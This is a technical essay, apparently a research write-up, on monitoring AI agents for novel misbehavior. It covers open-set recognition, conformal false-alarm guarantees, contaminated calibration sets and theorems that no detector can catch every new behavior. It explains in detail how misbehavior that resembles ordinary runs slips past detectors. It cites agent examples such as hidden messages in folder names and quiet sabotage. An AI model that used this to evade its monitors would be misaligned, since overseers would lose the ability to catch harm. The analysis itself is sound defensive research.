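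*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) shows how much features from before the network's last layer can help distinguish members of a class from unknown images. For one ImageNet class, the average top logit was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently mistook for members. The paper's score, which also uses the earlier features, averaged 0.65 for the real members and 0.37 for those unknown images.

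### A small volume can hold all of the harm

Suppose the theorem held in full and in the right space. Let A be the region that the detector accepts, and let q be the probability density of some new kind of misbehavior. Then

miss rate = ∫_A q(x) dx

A limit on open space risk restricts A but does not restrict q. If the new behavior falls entirely inside A, the detector misses all of it, however small A is. For example, when the coding agent adds a login page but leaves out one security check, its activations probably lie very close to those of ordinary coding runs, and the detector has to accept that area to be usable. Open space also excludes the balls around the training examples, so harm inside them adds nothing to the measured risk.

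Turning a volume into a probability requires an assumption about q. Scheirer and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, which says that far from the data we should treat all labels as equally likely because we have no reason to prefer any of them. If we also assumed that novel misbehavior is spread evenly through S_o, the miss rate would equal A's share of the volume. An even spread is hard to believe for an agent that misbehaves with the same model, tools and instructions it uses for ordinary work.

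Volume is also a poor guide to how far the accepted region extends when there are many features. A ball with 90% of the radius of S_o fills 81% of it in two dimensions, but only about 0.003% in a hundred. A detector could therefore accept nearly everything around the data while its accepted region fills only a tiny fraction of S_o.

The theorem doesn't bound false alarms either, since their rate depends on how many ordinary runs fall outside A.

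### Openness and the number of unknown kinds

Researchers have also tried to describe how hard an open-set problem is. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure called openness, which is 0 when testing involves no new classes and approaches 1 as they multiply. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, corrected the formula, which could give negative values, to

openness = 1 − √( 2·C_train / (C_train + C_test) )

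C_train is the number of classes in training, and C_test is the number in testing, including both known and unknown classes. With 10 known and 10 unknown classes, C_test is 20, and the openness is 1 − √(20/30), or about 0.18. With the same 10 known classes, openness rises to 0.57 with 90 unknown classes and 0.86 with 990.

Researchers can count the unknown classes in a benchmark because they chose them, but an operator trying to detect new misbehavior doesn't know how many kinds are still to come. The number isn't even well defined, since "agents attack another company" could count as one kind or twenty. This is a problem for methods that need the number. Geng and colleagues describe one that sets its rejection threshold at half the openness. With 10 known classes, the threshold would be 0.09 if there are 10 unknown classes and 0.43 if there are 990.

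The number of unknown classes may not matter much. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown ImageNet classes lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while choosing unknown classes more similar to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points. For agents, one new kind of harm that closely resembles ordinary work is probably a bigger problem for detection than a hundred very unusual kinds.

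### What are an agent's known classes?

Photographs of animals come with obvious classes. Agent runs do not, and the choice determines what a rejection means:

| Known classes | Meaning of "unknown" | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of task | A task unlike those in training | A customer's first request for help with taxes | Sabotage during a routine bug fix |
| Patterns of tool use | An unfamiliar sequence of actions | A clever but legitimate shortcut | A private file sent to the wrong person with the usual email tool |
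| Catalogued failures, plus ordinary runs | Neither ordinary nor a known failure | A rare kind of ordinary run | A new failure that resembles ordinary work |

Task types are the easiest to label, since the user's request usually reveals them, but they are the least related to harm. Patterns of tool use are closer to what the agent did. They might have exposed the agents that left each other messages in folder names, if the classes had recorded folder names.

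Using known failures as classes requires labelled examples of harm, but it makes some classification errors harmless. If the classifier mistakes a new way of stealing credentials for an old one, it still raises an alarm. It misses a harmful run only when it labels the run ordinary. The ordinary class is necessary, because without it every ordinary run would count as unknown, but it is very broad. The average of coding runs and travel bookings may resemble neither, and a region wide enough to hold both would also include much of what lies between them. Bendale and Boult used one average per class for simplicity and suggested several as an improvement. For an agent, the best choice may be to split ordinary runs by task type and add the known failures as further classes.

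A run can also belong to several classes at once. OpenMax often rejected photographs that showed more than one object. It rejected one labelled as a kind of lizard that also showed a jeep, but recognized the lizard and the jeep when given each separately. A long agent run might include research, coding and email, so a detector that scores whole runs this way would probably flag many harmless runs that mix tasks. Scoring shorter stretches would help, but it could miss a harmful plan whose separate steps all look ordinary.

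### Do better classifiers reject better?

Vaze and colleagues asked whether open-set recognition needs specialized methods. On the standard small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between networks' accuracy on known classes and their AUROC at detecting unknown ones. On one benchmark, where a network learns 20 classes of photographs and must reject 180 others, longer training and other standard improvements raised the AUROC of plain softmax confidence from 57.7% to 82.7%, above the 79.3% reported for the best specialized method.

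Across different types of network on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. These figures deserve some caution because Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a later audit that found the sets of supposedly unknown images overlapped with the known classes by more than 40%.

Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are better calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But calibration describes predictions on known classes, so their explanation also has to assume that new classes produce low confidence. That assumption failed for the network that mistook dogs for trucks.

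Work since 2025 supports a weaker version of the finding. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) used a model that correctly classified known types of epileptic seizure only 55% to 74% of the time. Its AUROC on unknown types was 64% with energy and 55% with softmax confidence, which the researchers attribute partly to the weak classifier. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) compared two models that recognized known cows from their muzzles with 99.5% and 99.9% accuracy. When the test included unknown cows, their error rates were 2.8% and 1.6% at the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. High accuracy went with good rejection, but the two cattle models had a large relative difference in error rates despite nearly equal accuracy.

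The choice of score matters even when the classifier stays the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested several scores, including the largest logit, which Vaze and colleagues had recommended. They used five networks and four sets of unknown images, and counted how often each system named a known image correctly or rejected an unknown one. On the set built to avoid overlap with ImageNet, switching from the largest logit to their own score raised this accuracy from 64.1% to 69.3% on the oldest network and from 72.3% to 78.8% on one of the newest. Softmax confidence also beat the largest logit in 18 of the 20 comparisons.

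A guard model that gets better at recognizing catalogued failures will therefore probably get somewhat better at rejecting new ones, if its features still separate the two. But the evidence is a correlation across image classifiers, which does not bound any one guard's miss rate. The threshold behind these accuracy figures also came from a validation set that included 10,000 unknown images, and an operator has no such sample of future misbehavior.

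## Conformal tests and their guarantee on false alarms

An operator who has no sample of future misbehavior usually has plenty of ordinary runs. Conformal tests use these runs to set a threshold with a proven limit on the false-alarm rate. The limit holds for any score and any number of calibration runs. The proof assumes only that the ordinary runs in the calibration set and those in deployment are exchangeable, but this is hard to maintain for agents.

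### The rank of a new run

Runs are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are runs from a randomly shuffled archive. Runs whose scores rise from month to month are not exchangeable, because a run's position helps predict its score.

Let s₁, …, s_n be the scores of n calibration runs and s the score of a new one. The conformal p-value is

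p = (1 + number of calibration runs with sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the operator is willing to accept. The numerator is the new run's rank from the top among all n + 1 runs. If four of 999 calibration runs score at least as high as the new run, it ranks fifth of 1,000 and p is 0.005.

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, apply it to particle physics and give a short proof:

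1. Suppose the new run is ordinary and no two scores are equal.
2. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the new run has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of taking each rank R from 1 to n + 1.
3. Since p = R/(n + 1), an alarm means that R is at most α(n + 1). The number of such ranks is α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. The probability of an alarm is that number divided by n + 1, which is at most α.

If some scores are equal, the formula counts every tie against the new run. This can only raise p, so the limit still holds.

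With 999 calibration runs and α = 1%, ten of the 1,000 possible ranks lead to an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1000, however unusual the run is. With only 50 calibration runs, it would be 1/51, or about 2%, so a test at the 1% level could never raise an alarm. Such a test needs at least 99 calibration runs to be able to raise one.

Step 2 fails if the detector was trained on the calibration runs, because it would probably rate them as less unusual than new ordinary runs. The operator therefore has to fix the scoring rule first, then calibrate on runs that were not used to build it.

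The chance that a run is ordinary depends partly on how common misbehavior is and what scores it gets. The p-value formula includes neither, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean that the run has a 0.5% chance of being ordinary.

### Any score passes, even noise

The test uses only the order of the scores, so it works with energy, perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or another model's rating of the run. If retraining lowers every energy by 5, the operator can rescore the calibration runs and get the same p-values as before.

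The theorem holds for a random detector, which flags 1% of ordinary runs and 1% of harmful ones, just as it does for an excellent detector.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that an email was phishing. They calibrated a conformal threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target of at most 1% false alarms. With a threshold tuned in the usual way on validation emails, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of phishing emails. The conformal threshold lowered the false alarm rate to 0.8% and the detection rate to 87.5%. Calibration left the ranking of the emails unchanged, so reducing false alarms meant missing more phishing emails.

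The drop in bad emails caught was much larger with GPT-4o, which used only ten different scores across the whole collection. A threshold has to lie between two of these scores, and the only threshold that met the target produced 0.1% false alarms and caught 56.4% of the bad emails, down from 88.7% with the usual threshold. In a separate test with some randomness in the answers, averaging three answers per email instead of using one raised the share caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms near 0.5% in both cases. The averages took 105 different values, which allowed more possible thresholds. A monitor that asks a language model to rate runs from 1 to 10 is likely to have the same problem of too few scores.

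### An average over calibration sets

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over both new runs and calibration sets. An operator normally draws one calibration set and uses it for months, so the actual rate during that time may be higher or lower than 1%.

With 999 calibration runs and a 1% level, the detector flags any run that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. If the ten highest scores happen to be unusually extreme, the threshold is too high and the false-alarm rate stays below 1% for as long as the operator keeps that set. If they happen to be mild, it stays above 1%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the exact distribution of this long-run rate for a score without ties:

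false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is α(n + 1) rounded down

Here the distribution is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and 95% of its probability between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The operator with a million runs expects 10,000 false alarms but could easily get 5,000 or 17,000. About 7% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 1.5%. The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so with 9,999 calibration runs the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

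Statisticians call the average guarantee marginal validity. A stronger guarantee, calibration-conditional validity, means that with a probability of, say, 90% over the choice of calibration set, the false-alarm rate for that particular set stays within the limit. The operator can achieve this with a stricter threshold. If the detector flags only runs that score above the sixth-highest calibration score, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(6, 994) distribution and is below 1% for about 93% of calibration sets. The average rate is then 0.6%, and the detector catches less misbehavior.

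This works for a threshold the operator chose in advance. Bates and colleagues also provide adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once, which matters if the operator picks one after looking at the results. The adjustment makes alarms harder to trigger. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one version raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. At the 1% level, only the top four ranks would then lead to an alarm.

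### Many runs at once

An operator who tests many runs together can also limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false (the share counts as zero if there are no alarms). The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For m runs and a target rate q, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k runs with the smallest p-values.

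The original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new run looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is positive, which roughly means that the p-values tend to rise and fall together. Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps the false discovery rate below q under positive dependence. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets.

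The procedure needs many calibration runs when harm is rare. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 runs with q = 10% and 999 calibration runs. Flagging a single run would require a p-value of at most 0.0001, but the smallest possible is 0.001. The procedure therefore flags either nothing or at least ten runs, so one harmful run on its own goes unreported however strange it is. To flag 100 harmful runs among a million, the operator would need roughly 100,000 calibration runs, even if every harmful run scored above all of them. The procedure also needs the whole batch of p-values before it can flag anything, which is awkward if the aim is to stop an agent during an attack.

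A "false" discovery here means a flagged run from the same distribution as the calibration set. A flagged job that is harmless but of a kind the agent has never done therefore counts as a true discovery, so a false discovery rate of 10% does not mean that 90% of alarms involve harm.

Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on standard datasets with a target false discovery rate of 20%. They used a refinement that estimates how many of the cases are ordinary. The "unlucky" columns below show the false discovery rate that one calibration set in ten exceeds.

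| Dataset | Detection, ordinary p-values | Detection, adjusted p-values | Unlucky rate, ordinary | Unlucky rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| ALOI (images of objects) | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

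The same guarantee applies in every row, but the detection rate ranges from 0% to 98%. Adjusting the p-values removes almost no detections on the Shuttle data, where the outliers are easy to find, but it removes most of the detections on the digits.

Some other standard tests fail outright. Fisher's method combines the p-values of m runs into one verdict about the whole group, by computing

−2 · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_m)

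and raising an alarm if the sum is too large for m independent p-values. It would be a natural choice for spotting hundreds of agents that each behave only slightly oddly. But Bates and colleagues proved that with three times as many new runs as calibration runs, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%. With ever more new runs it approaches 50%.

The correlation between any two terms is only 1/(n + 2) for n calibration runs, or about 0.1% when n is 999, but the sum includes so many pairs that these correlations add up. With 2,997 new runs, the variance of the sum is about 1 + 2,996/1,001, or four times, what it would be under independence, so its standard deviation doubles. Fisher's cutoff, which should be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, is then only 0.82 above it, and ordinary groups exceed it 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is above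 71.7%.

There is a repair. Let F be Fisher's sum and γ the number of new runs per calibration run. The operator compares

(F + 2m(√(1 + γ) − 1)) / √(1 + γ)

with the usual cutoff, which brings the spread back to normal without moving the mean. This still assumes that the ordinary runs are independent of one another.

### What breaks exchangeability for agents

The most obvious threat to the guarantee is a new version of the model. It may write longer reasoning or prefer other tools, and so raise the scores of good runs. When Araz and Spannowsky stretched the scores of simulated ordinary data by 25%, a test at the 5% level produced about 10% false alarms. Bista and colleagues cite a general bound for such cases. If the total variation distance between old and new ordinary runs is ε, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε, a test at level α has a false-alarm rate of at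 most α + ε. This is reassuring only if ε is small compared with α. If ε is 5%, for example, a 1% test could have up to 6% false alarms.

Bista and colleagues recommend a fresh calibration set after every update to the scoring model, and the same rule makes sense for updates to the agent. Collecting 99 or more runs per update isn't much work, but somebody has to make sure that the new runs are ordinary.

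New users and tasks can break the assumption more gradually. The overall false-alarm rate may even stay at 1% while one group gets nearly all the alarms, like the Swahili speakers in the earlier example. Comparing each run only with calibration runs from its own group, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration, partly fixes this. The same proof then applies within each group. Araz and Spannowsky compared pooled and separate calibration on simulated data in six groups. The p-values of ordinary cases should average 0.5. With pooled calibration, the overall average was 0.5, but the group averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. Separate calibration brought every group to 0.5.

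The operator has to define the groups before looking at the scores, and each group needs at least 99 calibration runs to test at the 1% level. Splitting by language, task and customer together would leave most groups with too few runs.

Operators can also check the exchangeability assumption directly. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) sets a 1% conformal threshold for ATLAS particle detector data collected weeks apart, and tests the assumption by measuring the false-alarm rate on later data known to be clean. For agents, this would mean reviewing a random sample of recent runs. Without such a review, operators cannot tell from the p-values alone whether a rise in alarms comes from drift or from more misbehavior.

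### Several steps from one run

Scoring single steps makes long runs easier to monitor and seems to provide far more calibration data. But steps from the same run share a task, a user and often a mistake, so they are not exchangeable with a step from a new run.

Suppose the calibration set has 20 runs of 50 steps each and, as an extreme case, all steps in a run have the same score. A step in a new run gets a p-value below 1% only if at most nine of the 1,000 calibration steps score at least as high. Because the calibration scores come in blocks of 50, this happens only when the new run outscores all 20 calibration runs, which has a probability of 1/21. The false-alarm rate is therefore 4.8% instead of 1%, and every step in a falsely flagged run triggers an alarm.

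*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes the same problem for repeated observations of one person. A simple solution is to draw one observation at random from each group, which the survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls "subsampling once". For agents, this would mean drawing one random step from each calibration run and comparing the new run's own random step with them. The example then has 20 calibration scores and a smallest p-value of 1/21, so the operator can see that there are too few scores for a 1% test.

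More elaborate methods keep all the observations. They usually assume that the groups are exchangeable with one another and that the observations within each group are too, the two conditions set out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026). The second assumption is doubtful for agents. An agent typically reads files first and edits them later, so the order of its steps carries a lot of information.

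*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal test to label individual steps of language-model agents as successful or failing in simulated household and science tasks. Its error bound assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is hard to defend when several steps come from the same run. It is probably safest to give each run one score, such as that of its most unusual step, and to calibrate on scores computed the same way. The guarantee then applies to whole runs and holds even when the steps within a run are dependent.

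### Reweighting when the mix changes

Sometimes the operator knows how deployment will differ from calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for a change in the mix of inputs. The idea is to give each calibration run a weight

w(x) = probability of x in deployment / probability of x in calibration

where x is whatever has changed, such as the type of task. The p-value becomes a weighted rank:

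p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration runs with sᵢ ≥ s) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration runs)

Suppose 899 of 999 calibration runs are coding tasks and 100 are research tasks, and that ordinary research runs always score higher than coding runs. The unweighted test at 1% flags a new research run if its score is among the top ten of the 101 research scores, including its own, which happens 9.9% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate stays at about 1% while research makes up a tenth of the traffic, but rises to 5% if research grows to half.

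The weights are 50/90, or about 0.56, for coding runs and 50/10, or 5, for research runs. Each research run now has so much weight that the test flags a new one only if it is among the top two of 101. The test therefore flags 2% of research runs, which is 1% of all traffic, as intended.

The correction makes the calibration set less informative. A common formula for its effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 999 weighted runs are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on predictions of aircraft wing noise, using prediction ranges that should have missed 10% of the true values. After a shift in the test data, the ranges missed 17.8%. With the correct weights they missed 9.2%, though the results varied more from one calibration set to the next.

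The method needs to know a good deal:

- It needs the weights, at least up to a constant factor. The operator can estimate them from unlabelled runs, but the exact guarantee holds only for the true ones.
- Everything that occurs in deployment must also have been possible in calibration. If the calibration set could never have included a legal task, no weight can make up for that.
- Given x, ordinary runs must look the same as before. A new model that handles the same tasks differently violates this, and weighting by task does not help.

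Araz and Spannowsky warn that estimating weights from live traffic can also absorb part of the signal the detector is meant to find. If the weights depend on which tools the agent used, and misbehaving agents use one tool unusually often, the correction will treat heavy use of that tool as normal. It seems safer to weight only by things that are fixed before the agent acts, such as the user's request.

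Weighting also invalidates the proof for Benjamini-Hochberg, because weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence it relies on. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) identified this problem and introduced a more complicated procedure that controls the false discovery rate. On a bank's marketing data, the two procedures disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 cases, and Benjamini-Hochberg stayed within its target in all the paper's experiments. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) has since proved that Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed the target with weighted p-values. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration points, eight tests and a target of 10%, the false discovery rate is 11.4%. The largest weight in that example is 137 times the smallest, so moderate weights are probably a minor concern. However, an operator who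 needs a proof should use Jin and Candès's procedure.

### Misbehavior in the calibration set

So far we have assumed that all the calibration runs are ordinary. In practice, some may contain misbehavior that nobody noticed, particularly if the operator collected them from real traffic.

Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration runs contain the same unnoticed misbehavior, and the detector separates perfectly, always scoring runs with this misbehavior higher than ordinary ones. If the misbehavior occurs again, the new run and the 20 old ones are exchangeable, so the new run's rank among the 21 is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 21. The test raises an alarm only for the top ten ranks, so it flags the new run with probability 10/21, or about 48%. With a clean calibration set, it would flag the run every time.

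In general, with c such runs in the calibration set, the detection rate is 10/(c + 1) once c exceeds 9. Up to nine such runs do not lower the detection rate, while 99 reduce it to 10%. The false-alarm rate stays well below its guaranteed limit. In the example with 20 such runs, it is zero because no ordinary run can score above the tenth-highest calibration score. An operator who monitors only false alarms would therefore conclude that the detector works well.

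Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a general version. With n₀ ordinary and n₁ contaminated calibration runs,

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − G)

where G is the average share of the contaminated runs that score at or below the threshold. In the example G is 11/20, and the bound comes to about 0.1%. Contamination can raise the false-alarm rate only if the misbehavior tends to score low. The worst case is G = 1, when none of the contaminated runs scores above the threshold. The bound is then 1.02%, so a 2% contamination of the calibration set barely affects false alarms even at worst. Its cost falls almost entirely on detection. (This covers the calibration set only. If the same runs also helped to train the score, the detector may have learned to find them normal.)

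Trying to repair the calibration set by deleting its highest-scoring runs without looking at them can raise the false-alarm rate. If the set was already clean, deleting the top 20 of 999 runs lowers the threshold from the tenth-highest score to the 29th-highest and raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.9%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the highest-scoring runs and remove only confirmed misbehavior. In the example with 20 contaminated runs, checking the top ten and removing them would raise the detection rate from 10/21 to 19/21. They tested both repairs on six sets of images at a 1% level, checking the top 50 scores. The detection rates below are relative to doing nothing.

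| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarms at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination | Relative detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Delete the highest scores unchecked | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Check 50 and remove confirmed outliers | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| Perfect cleaning | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Unchecked deletion caught the most misbehavior, but partly because it lowered the threshold too far and broke the false-alarm guarantee. Checking 50 runs got most of the benefit of perfect cleaning. When the same 50 checks were used to build a small clean calibration set from randomly chosen runs, the test caught nothing, because 50 runs are too few for a 1% test.

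These experiments had correct labels for every image they checked. With novel misbehavior, the reviewer has to recognize that something is harmful when nobody has described it before. A reviewer who opened a high-scoring run and found odd folder names in a software store might well have attributed them to a clumsy agent and left the run in the calibration set.

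## Why no detector can guarantee to catch every novel behavior

Even a perfectly clean calibration set would not guarantee a low miss rate. If novel behavior can look like anything, an operator with unlimited, correctly labelled ordinary runs and exact knowledge of their distribution still could not promise a detection rate above the false-alarm rate.

### A short proof

Let a(x) be the probability that the detector raises an alarm on run x. This is 0 or 1 for a detector with a fixed threshold and can lie in between for a detector that uses randomness. The false-alarm rate f is the average of a(x) over ordinary runs, and the detection rate d is the average of a(x) over the novel runs.

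1. Since a(x) averages f over ordinary runs, some ordinary runs have an a(x) of at most f.
2. Let the novel behavior produce only runs of this sort.
3. The detector then flags each novel run with a probability of at most f, so d is at most f.

The detector may depend on calibration data. In that case a(x) also averages over calibration sets, and the proof is the same.

In the worst case, a detector with a fixed threshold catches no novel runs, because they can all score below the threshold. A detector that flags 1% of all runs at random has a better worst case, since it catches 1% of any behavior. No detector with the same false-alarm rate can guarantee a higher detection rate.

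Step 2 builds the misbehavior out of ordinary runs, which is sometimes realistic. For example, an agent may send a file to an outside accountant when the record doesn't show whether the client agreed. But a detector can also miss novel runs that look different from ordinary ones. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) start from the fact that a score compresses a whole input into one number, so many different inputs share a score. A novel behavior can make some of these inputs more common and others less common without changing how often each score occurs.

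In their example, ordinary data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, forming a round cloud of points, and the score is the density, which depends only on distance from the center. The novel data come from moving every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the center. A plot would clearly show a line instead of a cloud, but the scores have exactly the same distribution, so every threshold flags ordinary and novel data at the same rate. Another score would easily detect the line but would fail on some other pattern.

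### A ceiling for any particular behavior

Most novel behaviors are not the worst case. How much of one a detector can catch depends on how far its distribution Q is from the distribution P of ordinary runs. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, which also served to bound the effect of drift on false alarms:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. "The score is above the threshold" is one such event. Its probability is f for ordinary runs and d for novel ones, so

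d ≤ f + TV(P, Q)

If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the distance between the two score distributions is 0.2, a detector catches at most 21% of the novel runs, whatever its threshold. A better score might raise this limit, because computing a score can lose information from the complete records. But no score can add information, so the distance between the score distributions is at most the distance between the distributions of complete records. If that distance is also 0.2, no score can raise the limit.

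Detectors often fall well short of the ceiling. The last column below assumes that scores for ordinary and novel behavior follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for novel behavior shifted upward.

| Total variation distance | Ceiling at 1% false alarms | Detection with shifted bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 83% |

An operator can't compute the ceiling for behavior that nobody has seen, because the formula requires Q. A detector may also fall short of the ceiling, since even knowing that the distance is 1 would not be enough to work out which runs to flag.

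Drift creates a further limit when an operator updates a detector with unlabelled traffic. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) compares two situations that produce identical traffic. In one, ordinary work has changed and now includes more unusual but harmless runs. In the other, ordinary work is unchanged, and a share π of the traffic is misbehavior that looks exactly like the most unusual ordinary runs. Without labels, a detector has to treat the two situations alike.

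Suppose the misbehavior resembles the most unusual 1% of ordinary runs and makes up 5% of traffic. Runs of this sort are then 5% + 0.95% = 5.95% of everything. To keep false alarms at 1% in the harmless situation, the detector can flag only about 17% of them, so it catches at most 17% of the misbehavior in the other situation. The general limit is

d ≤ f / (π + f·(1 − π))

If 100 runs in a million are harmful, the limit is 99% and hardly matters. It matters during a large incident, when misbehavior makes up a substantial part of the traffic and is hardest to distinguish from a change in ordinary work.

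### Can an algorithm learn the right detector?

The proof above put no restriction on the novel behavior. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked which restrictions would be enough. In their setting, an algorithm gets examples of ordinary data and returns a detector, whose error is

error = (1 − π)·f + π·(1 − d)

where π is again the share of novel data. Detection is learnable if, with more and more examples, the error approaches the lowest that any detector in a given family can achieve. The speed of this approach has to be the same for every pair of ordinary and novel distributions that the theory allows.

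If all pairs of ordinary and novel distributions are allowed, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that contains more than one way of flagging inputs. Overlap between the two distributions is enough to cause this, because when an input could come from either one, the best decision depends on π, the share of inputs that are novel. Accepting the input is right only if novel data are rare, and ordinary examples contain no information about how rare they are.

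Fang and colleagues then ruled out overlap by assuming disjoint supports, which roughly means that no input can come from both distributions. Under this assumption, a perfect detector exists for every pair of distributions, but the algorithm still has to find it. They proved that finding it is impossible, under two mild conditions, for any family of detectors with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a family can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. It is finite for typical neural networks of a fixed size, and in ordinary classification a finite VC dimension makes learning possible.

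There is also a proven positive result for detectors built from standard neural networks, including those that use softmax confidence or energy. If the normal and novel data have disjoint supports, meaning they share no inputs, a large enough network can make detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Agent runs technically satisfy this condition, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 10,000 tokens per run allow a finite number of runs, about 10^50,000. But if we assume only disjoint supports, a learner has no reason to accept any run it hasn't seen. New runs are almost never exact copies of old ones, so a detector that avoided every miss would flag nearly everything. Its error would become small only after it had seen almost every run that agents are likely to produce, and no operator could collect that many examples.

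Similar impossibility theorems hold when success is measured by AUROC instead of error. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

These results require one learning speed for all cases, which may be too much to ask. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, therefore distinguish two kinds of learnability:

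- Uniform learnability means that some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every allowed pair of distributions. An operator could plan to collect 50,000 runs and then stop.
- Non-uniform learnability means that the algorithm always finishes with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the case and has no upper limit. An operator would know that the collection will end, but not when.

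Garov and Chaudhuri proved that disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. Suppose ordinary runs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and after some finite number of examples, the learner decides which points to flag. Now suppose the ordinary distribution has a tiny gap, with all of the novel behavior at a single point inside it. The supports are disjoint, so a perfect detector exists. But if the gap is narrow enough, probably none of the examples would have fallen there, so the learner gets the same data and makes the same decision.

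The gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so to catch the novel behavior with probability d wherever the gap is, the learner has to flag every point with a probability of about d. It then flags ordinary runs at that rate too, so the guaranteed detection rate again can't exceed the false-alarm rate.

They show that any learner has an error of at least π(1 − π) in some case. Their construction gives a stronger bound. If the learner flags a share f of the line, its error averaged over all positions of the gap is about (1 − π)·f + π·(1 − f), which is never below the smaller of π and 1 − π. When novel runs are the minority, the smaller value is π, which is exactly the error of a detector that never raises an alarm. No learner can therefore guarantee a lower error than that detector.

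### The no-free-lunch theorem

The gap argument assumes that novel behavior is concentrated in a very small region. Garov and Chaudhuri give another argument that needs only a large variety of possible cases. It extends the no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning, which is roughly the result that no learning method is good at every problem.

They consider a collection of cases with an infinite VC dimension, which here means that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that the cases can divide between ordinary and novel in every possible way. The collection also has to allow any distribution of probability within each side. Then detection is not uniformly learnable. The proof works as follows:

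1. Suppose N examples were always enough. Choose 3N inputs that can be divided in every way.
2. Pick 2N of them at random to be ordinary and make them equally likely. The other N are novel and also equally likely.
3. The learner draws N examples, so it sees at most half of the ordinary inputs and none of the novel ones.
4. Nothing distinguishes the unseen ordinary inputs from the novel ones. If the learner flags all unseen inputs, its false-alarm rate is at least 50%. If it accepts them all, it misses everything.

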